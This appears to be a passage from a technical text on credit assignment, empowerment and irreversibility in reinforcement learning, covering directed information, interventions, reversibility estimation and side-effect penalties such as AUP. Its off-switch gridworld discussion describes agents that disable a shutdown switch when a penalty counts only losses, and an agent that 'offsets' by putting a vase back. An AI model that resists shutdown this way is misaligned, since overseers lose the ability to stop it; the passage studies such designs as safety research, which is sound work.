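I(A₁, …, Aₙ → O₁, …, Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁),

where i runs from 1 to n. Ordinary mutual information has the same terms except that each one uses all n actions, including those that come after Oᵢ. In the coin example, the second move reveals the first toss, but it comes too late to count. Every toss is independent of everything before it, so the directed information is 0.

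The missing 2 bits flow the other way. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe a conservation law that Massey proved with Peter Massey in 2005. The mutual information between two sequences is exactly the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to later actions. The second part is

Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁),

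with i running from 2 to n. For the agent that copies the coin, this gives 1 bit for the second move and 1 bit for the third.

In the four environments, the second part is always 0 because the agent's past actions already determine its past observations. Directed information therefore equals mutual information in these environments under any policy.

### Choosing a window of time

Massey's definition covers the whole run from the first step. Abel and colleagues generalize it so that the actions can come from any window, from step a to step b, and the observations from any other window, from step c to step d. Writing A_{a:b} for the actions from a to b inclusive, they define

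I(A_{a:b} → O_{c:d}) = Σ I(A_{a:min(b,i)}; Oᵢ | A_{1:a−1}, O_{1:i−1}),

where i runs from max(a, c) to d. For each observation in its window, the formula counts what the actions in their window have contributed so far. It holds fixed all the actions before the window and all the earlier observations, because an earlier event could have caused both the actions and the observations under study. If the action window comes entirely after the observation window, the sum has no terms and the value is 0.

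Abel and colleagues also prove that if we divide the window of actions into pieces, the values of the pieces sum to the value of the whole. Dividing it into single steps therefore gives another way to credit individual actions, and the credit each action gets depends on which observations we include.

| Environment | Final state, earlier states hidden | Final state, earlier states visible | All three states |
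|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Last-choice | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Record | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Parity | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

If the agent sees nothing until the end, there are no earlier observations to hold fixed, and the windowed credits equal the in-order credits. If it sees the memory throughout, first-choice gives no action credit for the final state. The first action determined that state, but the memory had already shown it two steps before, so the last observation added no information. Because windowed directed information counts only what each observation adds to the earlier ones, measuring lasting effects requires a window that starts early enough to include the step at which the effect first appeared.

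Abel and colleagues use this quantity to define a counterpart to empowerment. For one agent in one environment, they call I(A_{a:b} → O_{c:d}) the agent's empowerment E, and I(O_{c:d} → A_{a:b}) its plasticity P, which is how much its observations influence its actions. (Like effective empowerment, this E uses the agent's own policy. Their general definitions take a maximum over a set of agents for empowerment and over a set of environments for plasticity.) Their main theorem is that for all windows and every agent and environment,

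E + P ≤ m, where m = min{(b − a) log |O|, (d − c) log |A|},

with |O| and |A| the numbers of possible observations and actions.

The idea is sound, but the printed value of m needs correcting. A window from step a to step b inclusive contains b − a + 1 steps, not b − a. Suppose a fair coin decides the agent's single action, and the environment shows that action back. Then a = b = c = d = 1, so m is 0, but the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. The formula also pairs the number of possible observations with the window that contains the actions. Counting the symbols in each window gives

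m = min{(b − a + 1) log |A|, (d − c + 1) log |O|}.

This follows from the conservation law. The two flows add up to a single conditional mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of either the actions or the observations in their respective windows. Because each action comes before the observation with the same index, plasticity must count only observations from earlier steps. Otherwise the sum would count the one-step exchange twice and violate even the corrected limit.

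Abel and colleagues illustrate the limit with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever has no effect and a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, and the mouse learns nothing from the light. In the rooms in between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

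The limit applies only when both quantities use the same pair of windows, so an agent can have high empowerment at one time and high plasticity at another. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a set of notes on a seminar with Abel, Hadi (2026) reports that Abel described good exploration in these terms. The agent first acts to produce varied results, then adjusts its behaviour to what it has seen.

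### Agents that never vary

A limitation of all these credits is that they are 0 for any deterministic policy that starts from a fixed state in one of the four environments. Such a policy's actions have no entropy, like the first action of the agent that always opens with 0. The early-minus-late score is therefore also 0, even in first-choice.

Randomness in the environment doesn't solve the problem for directed information. A deterministic agent's next action follows from what it has observed, so the action adds no information once we hold the observations fixed. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) give an example with two states, only one of which lets the agent control what happens next. When they searched for a policy with high plasticity, they found one with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. This result isn't specific to the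 example, because they prove that a deterministic policy can always achieve the maximum of their objective.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. If empowerment means the influence a system actually exerts, this criterion would exclude every deterministic controller, including a thermostat that keeps a draughty room at 20 degrees. The criterion is more plausible if empowerment means the most influence the system could exert under any policy.

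We can answer the objection by intervening. Instead of waiting for the agent to vary its action, we set the action ourselves, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the rest of the run continue. For example, intervening can distinguish two agents in parity. One follows a fixed plan of 0, 0, 1. The other also plays 0 twice, then looks at the memory and plays whatever makes the final digit 1. In ordinary runs, both play 0, 0, 1 and end in 1 every time, so we can't tell them apart just by watching.

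If we set the first action at random, the fixed-plan agent ends in 0 half the time, so its first action gets a credit of 1 bit. The agent that looks corrects the change at the last step and still ends in 1, so its first action gets a credit of 0. Setting one action at a time gives credits of 1, 1, 1 for the fixed plan, which match the credits given all the other actions in parity's row of the first table. It gives 0, 0, 1 for the agent that looks, which match the credits in order in the same row. The early-minus-late score is 0 for the fixed plan and −1 for the agent that looks.

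Like any mutual information, these credits depend on the distribution we choose for the actions we set. They describe what the action could do and no longer describe how the agent behaves when we don't intervene.

### Actions that vary together

An agent whose actions vary can still produce misleading credits if the actions are correlated. Two agents in last-choice illustrate this. The planner tosses a coin before the run and plays the result three times. The copier tosses a coin for its first action and then repeats whatever digit is in the memory. Both produce 000 half the time and 111 the other half.

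| Measure, in last-choice | Planner | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, alone | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Observed, in order | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Observed, given all the others | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Setting one action at random | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Setting all three independently | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The observed in-order credits give an early-minus-late score of 1, the same as first-choice, even though the last action in this environment overwrites everything before it. An observer learns the final state from the first action, so the later actions remove no further uncertainty. The credits correctly describe what the observer learns, but they are wrong about what causes the final state for the planner, whose first action has no effect on its later ones. They are partly right about the cause for the copier, whose first action affects the final state through the two later actions that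 copy it.

Ay and Polani (2008), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, base their measure of influence on interventions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives the formula for their information flow from one variable to another, which for an action A and an outcome Y is

Σ p(a) Σ p(y | do(a)) log₂ [p(y | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(y | do(a′))].

The notation do(a) means that someone sets the action to a from outside, and the sums run over the actions a and a′ and the outcomes y. If we replace every do(a) with an observation of a, the formula becomes mutual information again. Setting the action cuts its link to whatever normally determines it, such as the planner's coin or the commuter's weather forecast, so the formula no longer counts associations due to a common cause. The fourth row of the table lists these flows.

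The flow from the copier's first action is 1 bit, all of which passes through later actions. According to *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), to isolate an action's direct effect we must also set either all the other possible sources of influence or enough of them to block every indirect path. In the last row, we do this by setting all three actions, and both agents then have the same credits as last-choice itself.

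The problem of the deterministic agent can return in that step. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) quotes Ay and Polani's definition of information flow, in which the action under study follows the distribution it would have after we set the others. Once we set the copier's first two actions, its third is certain, so the formula gives the third action 0 bits even though that action writes the final state. For the table, we avoid this by giving each action's options equal probabilities. Information flow therefore accounts for the common cause, but we still have to vary the actions ourselves.

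Interventions also have drawbacks. The copier's flows add up to 3 bits for an outcome with only 1 bit of entropy. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) notes that information flow can't be expected to follow a chain rule, so there is no general way to divide a total between the actions. The same paper questions how far an intervention, which disturbs the system, can measure influence in the undisturbed system. For example, if we set the planner's first action to 0 when its coin comes up 1, it plays 0, 1, 1, a sequence it would never produce without the intervention.

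*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) defines another interventional measure, causal information gain, as the entropy of the outcome before the intervention minus the average entropy afterwards. This gain can be negative. Suppose an agent never presses the button that turns on a lamp half the time. The lamp is always off, so its entropy is 0. If we press the button in half of the runs, the average entropy after the intervention is half a bit, and the gain is −0.5 bits. The information flow with the same intervention is 0.31 bits. Information flow is the better choice for dividing influence because the gain measures whether acting makes the outcome more predictable, rather than how much the action affects it.

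Directed information doesn't replace interventions either. It accounts for the order of events and conditions on the recorded past, but it can't control for an unrecorded cause. If the forecast is missing from the data, there is still directed information from the commuter's umbrella to the rain that follows. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel (2025) describes directed information as related to causality but less powerful than a full causal language.

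*Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) shows that if little directed information flows into a set of variables from the rest of the system, observing those variables gives nearly the same results as setting them. We can therefore read the effects of an agent's actions from ordinary runs when little else influences those actions. Independent coin tosses meet this condition exactly, so the credits in the first table measure causal influence as well as what an observer learns. A trained agent that responds to its surroundings usually doesn't meet it, and the more plastic the agent is, the less reliably its ordinary behaviour shows what each action does.

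## When a choice cannot be undone

In first-choice, the first action alone determines the final state. Most people would call such an action irreversible, but the word has several meanings, and they don't always apply to the same actions. It can mean that the agent cannot return to the earlier state, or can return only with luck or by taking a penalty. It can also mean that the agent can reach fewer states than before, or that the earlier state can no longer be inferred from the current one.

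### Four meanings of "irreversible"

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines the degree of reversibility φ(s, a) as the highest probability, over all policies, that an agent will ever be in state s again after taking action a there. An action is reversible if φ = 1. The paper calls an action irreversible only if φ = 0, whereas the definition given earlier includes any action with φ below 1.

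Suppose an agent jumps off a ledge. If there is no way back up, φ = 0. If there is a rope, and each attempt to climb it succeeds with probability 0.1, the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, so φ = 1. The jump is then reversible, but the climb takes ten attempts on average, and the chance of success within five is only 41%. If each attempt also has a 10% chance of snapping the rope, the agent is as likely to be stranded as to get back up, and φ = ½.

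The states of the four environments include the step number, which never decreases, so strictly speaking every action in them is irreversible. To compare the environments in the table, we therefore ignore the step number and consider only the memory. The last column assumes that the agent picks all three actions by fair coin tosses.

| Environment | Can the agent restore the memory it had before the first action? | End states within reach, before and after the first action | Bits about the first action in the final state |
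|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice | No | 2, then 1 | 1 |
| Last-choice | No | 2, then 2 | 0 |
| Record | No | 8, then 4 | 1 |
| Parity | Yes | 2, then 2 | 0 |

In last-choice, the agent can never make the memory blank again, but this does not limit its outcomes, since it can still reach either end state. The later actions also erase all record of the first. If the memory started at 0 instead of blank, the agent could restore it, and the other two columns would not change.

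An irreversible action can increase an agent's short-term options. Suppose a closet has a trapdoor that drops the agent into the middle of a hall with 100 squares, with no way back. In the closet, the agent can stay or drop, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. After the drop, it can stay or step in any of four directions, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

This result depends on the short horizon. The agent could already reach every square of the hall from the closet by dropping first. With a horizon long enough to cover all the squares, the closet has an empowerment of log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits and the hall log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. In a deterministic environment where the agent can always stay put, no action can raise empowerment at such a horizon, because every state the agent can reach after the action was already reachable before it.

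A count of options also doesn't show which options the agent has lost. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The agent may have as many reachable states as before, so its empowerment can stay the same even though the sushi is gone.

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of information about the past by backward predictive uncertainty, H(S, A | S′), which is the uncertainty about the previous state and action that remains once we see the new state. For the second of three coin-toss actions, it is 0 bits in record and 1 bit in each of the other three environments, but the missing bit is different in each. In last-choice, it is the old memory. In first-choice, it is the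 second action, which had no effect, and the old memory is still there. In parity, the old digit and the action are both uncertain, but either one would reveal the other. We can isolate the erasure of the state by also conditioning on the action, which gives H(S | S′, A). This is 1 bit in last-choice and 0 in the other three.

### What remains of a choice in the long run

The final state in the table comes only two steps after the first action. To see whether a choice has a permanent effect, we can let the run continue and follow I(A₁; Sₜ), the information that the state at step t carries about the first action.

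Suppose that every later action depends only on the current state. Once we know Sₜ, the first action then tells us nothing more about Sₜ₊₁, so I(A₁; Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) = 0. The chain rule lets us write the information in the two states together in either order:

I(A₁; Sₜ) + I(A₁; Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) = I(A₁; Sₜ₊₁) + I(A₁; Sₜ | Sₜ₊₁)

The second term on the left is 0, and the last term can't be negative, so I(A₁; Sₜ₊₁) ≤ I(A₁; Sₜ). This is the data processing inequality. The information can never grow, and the last term is the amount lost at each step.

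Suppose the agent makes a choice by a fair coin toss and the environment stores it as one bit, which then flips with probability 0.1 at every step. After t steps, the bit is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8ᵗ)/2.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the digit is wrong | 10% | 18% | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Bits about the choice | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

The limit is 0 bits, because after enough flips the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent chose.

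In general, the limit depends on the recurrent classes, which are sets of states that the process never leaves after entering and whose members it keeps revisiting. A finite process under a fixed policy always ends up in one. After a long time in a class, the probabilities of its states usually no longer depend on where the process entered, so the current state gives information about the first action only by showing which class the process is in. The limit of I(A₁; Sₜ) is then the information that A₁ carries about the class. The flipping digit has one class, containing both 0 and 1, while a digit that never flips has two and keeps the whole bit.

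Intermediate values are also possible. Suppose that at each step the digit flips with probability 0.1, freezes permanently at its current value with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays the same. "Frozen at 0" and "frozen at 1" are now separate classes. The digit freezes at its original value two thirds of the time, so the limit is 0.08 bits.

The exception is a periodic class, whose states fall into groups that the process visits in a fixed cycle. If the digit always flips at each step, there is only one class, but anyone who knows the step number can work out the original choice from the current digit. The phase of the cycle preserves the whole bit, so the full limit is the information that A₁ carries about the class and the phase together.

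Fawzi, Rahaman and Taheri (2024), in *Capacities of quantum Markovian noise for large times*, prove a related result about how much information a noisy quantum memory can hold indefinitely. Ordinary Markov chains are a special case. For them, the amount that can be stored without errors is log₂ of the number of recurrent classes, with a class of period d counted d times. A process with one class of period 1 and another of period 3 can hold log₂ 4 = 2 bits forever. Because the formula assumes a free choice of starting state, it gives an upper limit on the lasting effect of any first action. Singh and Datta (2025), in *Capacities of Highly Markovian Divisible Quantum Channels*, show that the excess over the amount that can be held forever eventually shrinks exponentially. In the flipping example, each step eventually leaves about 64% of the remaining information.

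A positive limit doesn't prove that the choice was irreversible. The copier plays last-choice by repeating whatever digit is in the memory. If it continues forever, the full bit from its first action stays in the memory, although the agent could erase that bit at any time by playing a different digit. Only a limit that stays positive under every policy of this kind shows that the agent can't erase the trace. A limit of 0 doesn't prove that the agent can go back, either. In the earlier example of a hall with four doors, all four rooms drop the agent into the same pit. The limit is 0 because the agent's position in the pit doesn't depend on which door it chose, but the agent can't get out.

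The argument fails for an agent that keeps a memory of its own. Suppose an agent in last-choice picks its first action by a coin toss and writes it down, picks its second by another toss, and then repeats the action it wrote down. The state carries 1 bit about the first action after the first step, 0 bits after the second and 1 bit after the third. The information grows at the third step because the third action depends on the agent's notes as well as on the state. If we count the notes as part of the state, the information stays at 1 bit throughout and the inequality holds again.

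### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Calculating φ exactly means searching over all policies, which is impractical in a large environment. Grinsztajn and colleagues replace the search with the simpler task of predicting which of two observations from the same run came first. If an agent often moves back and forth between two states, they will appear in both orders, but an intact vase comes before its broken pieces in every run.

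Let ψ(s, s′) be the probability that s′ comes after s, for a random pair of visits to the two states in the same run. The score for taking action a in state s is the average of ψ(s′, s) over the possible next states s′, so it measures how often the old state comes after the new one. The score is 0 for the trapdoor and ½ for two states that an agent visits over and over, where both orders are equally likely. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the score is at least half the probability of return under the policy that produced the recordings. A score of 0.01 therefore means that this policy returns at most 2% of the time.

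A low score may reflect only the agent's habits. If someone records a commuter only in the mornings, home always comes before the office, and the trip to work appears irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state. Any action it could reverse within K steps then has a score of at least ρᴷ/2.

That guarantee is very weak when K is large. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, the paper shows a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. With four equally likely moves, the guaranteed minimum score is below one in ten billion, which no estimate could distinguish from 0. In practice the method did much better, and its estimates in Sokoban closely matched the true reversibility.

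A neural network learns the scores by taking pairs of observations in shuffled order and estimating which came first. It needs no labels or reward, since the recordings already contain the correct order. Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimates in two ways. One method penalizes steps that look hard to reverse, so an agent may still take them for a large enough reward. The other rejects any action whose score is below a threshold and samples another.

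Their 2021 experiments used small environments. In one, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for at most 200 steps. With no reward except the penalty, the agent learned to last all 200. In a longer version with a limit of 50,000 steps, an agent that chose its actions at random but rejected the hard-to-reverse ones kept the pole up seemingly indefinitely, while two standard learning algorithms lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The estimator had trained only on random runs that lasted 20 steps on average. Pole balancing suits the method unusually well because a run fails only if the pole tips too far or the cart moves too far from the centre, so the agent only has to stay in recoverable positions.

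The other tests involved a goal as well as a danger. On a lawn crossed by a stone path, an ordinary agent took any route to its goal and ruined the grass, while the penalized agent kept to the path. The version that rejects actions never stepped on the grass during training, though it learned more slowly. In Sokoban, the penalty helped an agent solve all 1,000 levels in a set, because the agent spent less time in positions where a box was stuck.

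The right threshold depends on how random the environment is. On a grid beside a cliff, a random agent with no filter survived about 58 of 250 steps without wind, and a threshold of 0.1 was enough to keep it alive for all 250. When the wind pushed the agent towards the cliff 40% of the time, it survived only 12.5 steps with the same threshold and needed a threshold of 0.4 to stay alive. But on the lawn, thresholds above 0.4 made the agent reject so many moves that it never reached its goal, since even two states that the agent visits over and over have a score of only ½.

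### Measuring how much an action closes off

The probability of return, φ, is 0 for every permanent change, whether an agent breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break one therefore has no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues address this with relative reachability, which measures how many states an action makes unreachable.

They first define the reachability of state y from state x as

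R(x; y) = max E[γᵀ],

where T is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and the maximum is over all policies. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. With γ = 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability compares the current state x with a baseline state b, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

d(x; b) = (1/N) Σ max[R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0]

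The sum runs over all N states y. It counts only losses, so a state that has become easier to reach can't compensate for one that has become harder to reach. The agent then receives its ordinary reward minus a multiple of d.

A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight states, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is intact. With γ = 1 and the intact room as the baseline, breaking one vase puts half the states out of reach, so d = 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but by less with each vase. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one still gives 0.5 and breaking all of them gives almost exactly 1, so the last 99 vases together add no more than the first. The penalty for the trapdoor is only 1/101, because the agent loses the closet and keeps the hall. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some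 states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, it asks how well the agent could do if it switched to pursuing that reward. Let Qᵢ be the optimal action value under the i-th auxiliary reward, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

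Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the division keeps the result from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards. In this measure, the continuation policy for each auxiliary reward is the optimal one, so a change matters only if optimal play couldn't make up for it.

The idea behind AUP is that designers often get the reward function wrong and want to correct it later. If the agent has kept its ability to pursue many other goals, it can probably still pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues tested this on small grids with 30 auxiliary reward functions chosen at random. One grid had a crate that the agent could push into a corner, where it would be stuck. The ordinary agent did this because it was on the shortest route, while the AUP agent went around. Five random reward functions were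 enough to produce the careful behaviour, although none of them said anything about crates. This suggests that the ability to pursue one goal is correlated with the ability to pursue others, at least on a small grid. (POWER, a measure in a later section, also averages over random rewards.)

AUP also penalizes the agent for reaching its goal if doing so ends the run. Once the run ends, the agent can't pursue any auxiliary reward, so the penalty equals the scaling term and the agent gets 1 − λ for reaching a goal worth 1. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task.

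### Compared with what?

Both penalties need a baseline. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, makes the agent responsible for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent that tried to preserve the options it had at the start took the sushi off the belt to keep the person from eating it.

Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. In a second grid, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty as long as the vase is intact. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

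Turner and colleagues address both problems with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The penalty for moving the vase then applies once, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But this comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose a system will shut down unless the agent disables the off-switch within two steps, and one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that the system stays on. Disabling the switch immediately incurs little penalty, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it at the next step. With γ = 0.996, the penalty is at most 1, compared with 250 if the baseline were an actual shutdown.

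The remedy is to imagine the agent doing nothing for several more steps after each alternative, then compare the results. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later steps, which also includes effects that appear after that single step.

Turner and colleagues tested the design choices on five grids. An agent passed if it behaved as the designers wanted, which in the off-switch grid meant letting the shutdown happen.

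| Agent | Crate in corner | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet moving towards a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
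| AUP, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, all changes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch column shows why AUP counts gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps options it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it from interfering with the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues note that a penalty on all changes can also discourage improvements.

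In the table, a penalty's baseline and how it treats gains matter more than whether it uses states or reward functions. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same design choices as AUP. The results also depend on implementation details. When Krakovna and colleagues ran the off-switch test, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, but in the table AUP with that baseline fails the test.

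These baselines work only if doing nothing is safe and neutral. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty. Staying on the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

The same problem appears in first-choice, which has no neutral action. Suppose we treat action 0 as doing nothing and give AUP two auxiliary rewards, one for each end state. If the agent opens with 1, it gains one end state and loses the other, so the penalty is 2. The scaling term is 1, so AUP subtracts 2λ from the agent's reward. If the agent opens with 0, AUP subtracts nothing, although this settles the final state just as permanently. If we treated 1 as doing nothing instead, the penalties would be swapped. In last-choice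 and parity, neither opening is penalized, since the agent can still reach either end state afterwards.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value for the weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the agent operates, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that set thresholds from past errors. It also replaces the action values in AUP with arbitrary scoring functions and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A limit on the rate may not be enough for irreversible outcomes, because it still allows the first one to happen.

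## Measuring how much an action changes the reward

An irreversible action can greatly reduce the reward an agent can expect, or not reduce it at all. To measure the effect, we compare the expected reward after that action with the expected reward after another. The return of a single run doesn't show this difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that takes ten actions before reaching a goal. REINFORCE, a simple learning method, weights all ten actions by the same return, so it makes them all more likely, even if some slowed the robot down.

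### Advantage and action gap

The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

Adv^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Under an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of 0 and any worse action has a negative advantage. The size of a negative advantage is how much expected return the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. The action gap is this loss for the second-best action, so it is 0 if two actions tie for best.

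These costs divide up the loss in a whole run. In a deterministic environment, Adv∗(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ) = Rₜ + γV∗(Sₜ) − V∗(Sₜ₋₁). If we discount these terms and add them, every V∗ cancels except the first, because the final state has no further value:

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ Adv∗(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ) = G₁ − V∗(S₀)

The amounts by which each decision lowers the best return the agent can still get add up exactly to the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent got. In a random environment, this is true on average.

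Suppose the agent plays 0 three times. The reward is 1 for the sequence 111 in the record environment and 1 for ending in state 1 in the other three environments, so the agent loses a reward of 1 in all four.

| Environment | Cost of each action in the run 0, 0, 0 | Action gaps along an optimal run | The same differences if later play is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
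| Last-choice | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Record | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | ¼, ½, 1 |
| Parity | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In record, the first 0 rules out the reward, so later mistakes have no further effect. The gaps along the optimal run show that all three decisions matter. Last-choice and parity have the same rows because the agent can make up for its early actions in both.

The action gap measures the value lost by making a mistake once, which can be much smaller than the value lost by making it repeatedly. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Eating gives a reward of 1, but half the time it also sends the agent to a bad state that it can never leave. If γ = 0.9 and the bad state has a value of about −2.24, the risk slightly outweighs the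 reward. Eating once and then abstaining is worth −0.01, so the action gap is 0.01, while eating at every opportunity is worth −0.018. The action gap is also a poor measure of irreversibility, since eating once lowers the expected return by only 0.01 but has an even chance of trapping the agent forever.

The gap also depends on how finely we divide time. Bellemare and colleagues simulated a bicycle with steps of a hundredth of a second. A rider who steers badly for one step can correct it at the next, so a single bad step barely reduces the total reward, although steering badly for a few seconds would end in a fall. Small gaps matter in practice because a small error in the estimated values can make the wrong action look best. To widen the gap, they assume that an agent whose action leaves it in the same state will repeat that action. This raises the gap in the cake example to 0.018 without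 changing which action is best. DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, did better on Atari games with this change to its learning rule.

### Information about the return

We can measure how many bits of information the action gives about the return, instead of comparing average returns. In the table, the agent picks one of two actions by a fair coin toss.

| Return after each action | Action gap | Information |
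|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 0 or 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 bit |
| 0, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 | 1 | 0.0005 bits |
| 5, or an even chance of 0 or 10 | 0 | 1 bit |

The first two rows have the same mutual information because it doesn't depend on the size of the returns. The lottery ticket in the third row has the same gap as the first row, but the return is nearly always 0 whichever action the agent takes. In the last row, the two actions have the same average return, but anyone who sees the return can tell which action the agent took. The gap is therefore the better measure of how much the agent stands to gain or lose by its choice, while mutual information measures how easily an observer could detect the action's effect.

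A return with only two possible values can carry at most 1 bit of information about the action, however much else the action changes. A reward for the correct answer, for example, stays the same if the action changes the response but leaves the answer equally right or wrong. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, therefore also measures how much a choice affects the full text of the later response.

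Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that credit assignment is hard because this kind of information is scarce. The usual explanation is that rewards are sparse, but adding 1 to the reward at every step makes them no longer sparse and leaves the problem just as hard. This assumes that all runs have the same length. If reaching the goal ends the run, the extra reward encourages the agent to stay away from it.

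Let Z be the return from the current step onward. For each state and action, they measure how far the distribution of Z differs from its distribution in that state overall:

Σ p(z | s, a) log₂ [p(z | s, a) / p(z | s)]

This is the score d(a) from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, computed with the return instead of the resulting state. Its average over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes is I(A; Z | S). Arumugam and colleagues call an environment ε-information-sparse if this average is at most ε for every policy the learner might start with.

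For example, suppose record has 20 actions and gives a reward only for twenty 1s in a row. Every action along the winning run has a gap of 1. But a random agent's 20 actions together carry only about 0.00002 bits of information about the return, because almost every run earns no reward. Rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal would help because individual actions would then noticeably change the return.

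The paper also proposes two ways to credit a single step, which correspond to the earlier credits in order and given all the others. For the credit in order, it derives a convenient formula, the average of

log₂ [probability of the action given the state and the return / probability of the action given the state].

In the three-step record environment, a random agent's first action is 1 in half of all runs. It is 1 in every run that earns the reward, so the first action gets log₂ (1 / ½) = 1 bit of credit in those runs. Averaged over all runs, the first action's credit is 0.14 bits.

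Arumugam and colleagues claim that a step's credit given the rest of the run equals the uncertainty about that step's reward given the earlier steps. Their proof assumes that later states reveal nothing more about the reward, which is often false. If first-choice gives its reward immediately, the uncertainty about that reward is 1 bit, but the credit given the rest of the run is 0 because the next state already shows which action the agent took.

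The paper contains no experiments and leaves open how to use these quantities in a learning algorithm. Several later methods for training language models use similar quantities. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes IGPO, which credits each turn with the increase in the logarithm of the estimated probability of success. If a random agent in record happens to play 111, its chance of success rises from ⅛ to ¼, ½ and 1. Each action doubles the chance, so each gets 1 bit of credit. The advantages of the same actions under the random policy are ⅛, ¼ and ½, so the last action counts for more than the first if we measure differences in probability, but the same if we measure ratios.

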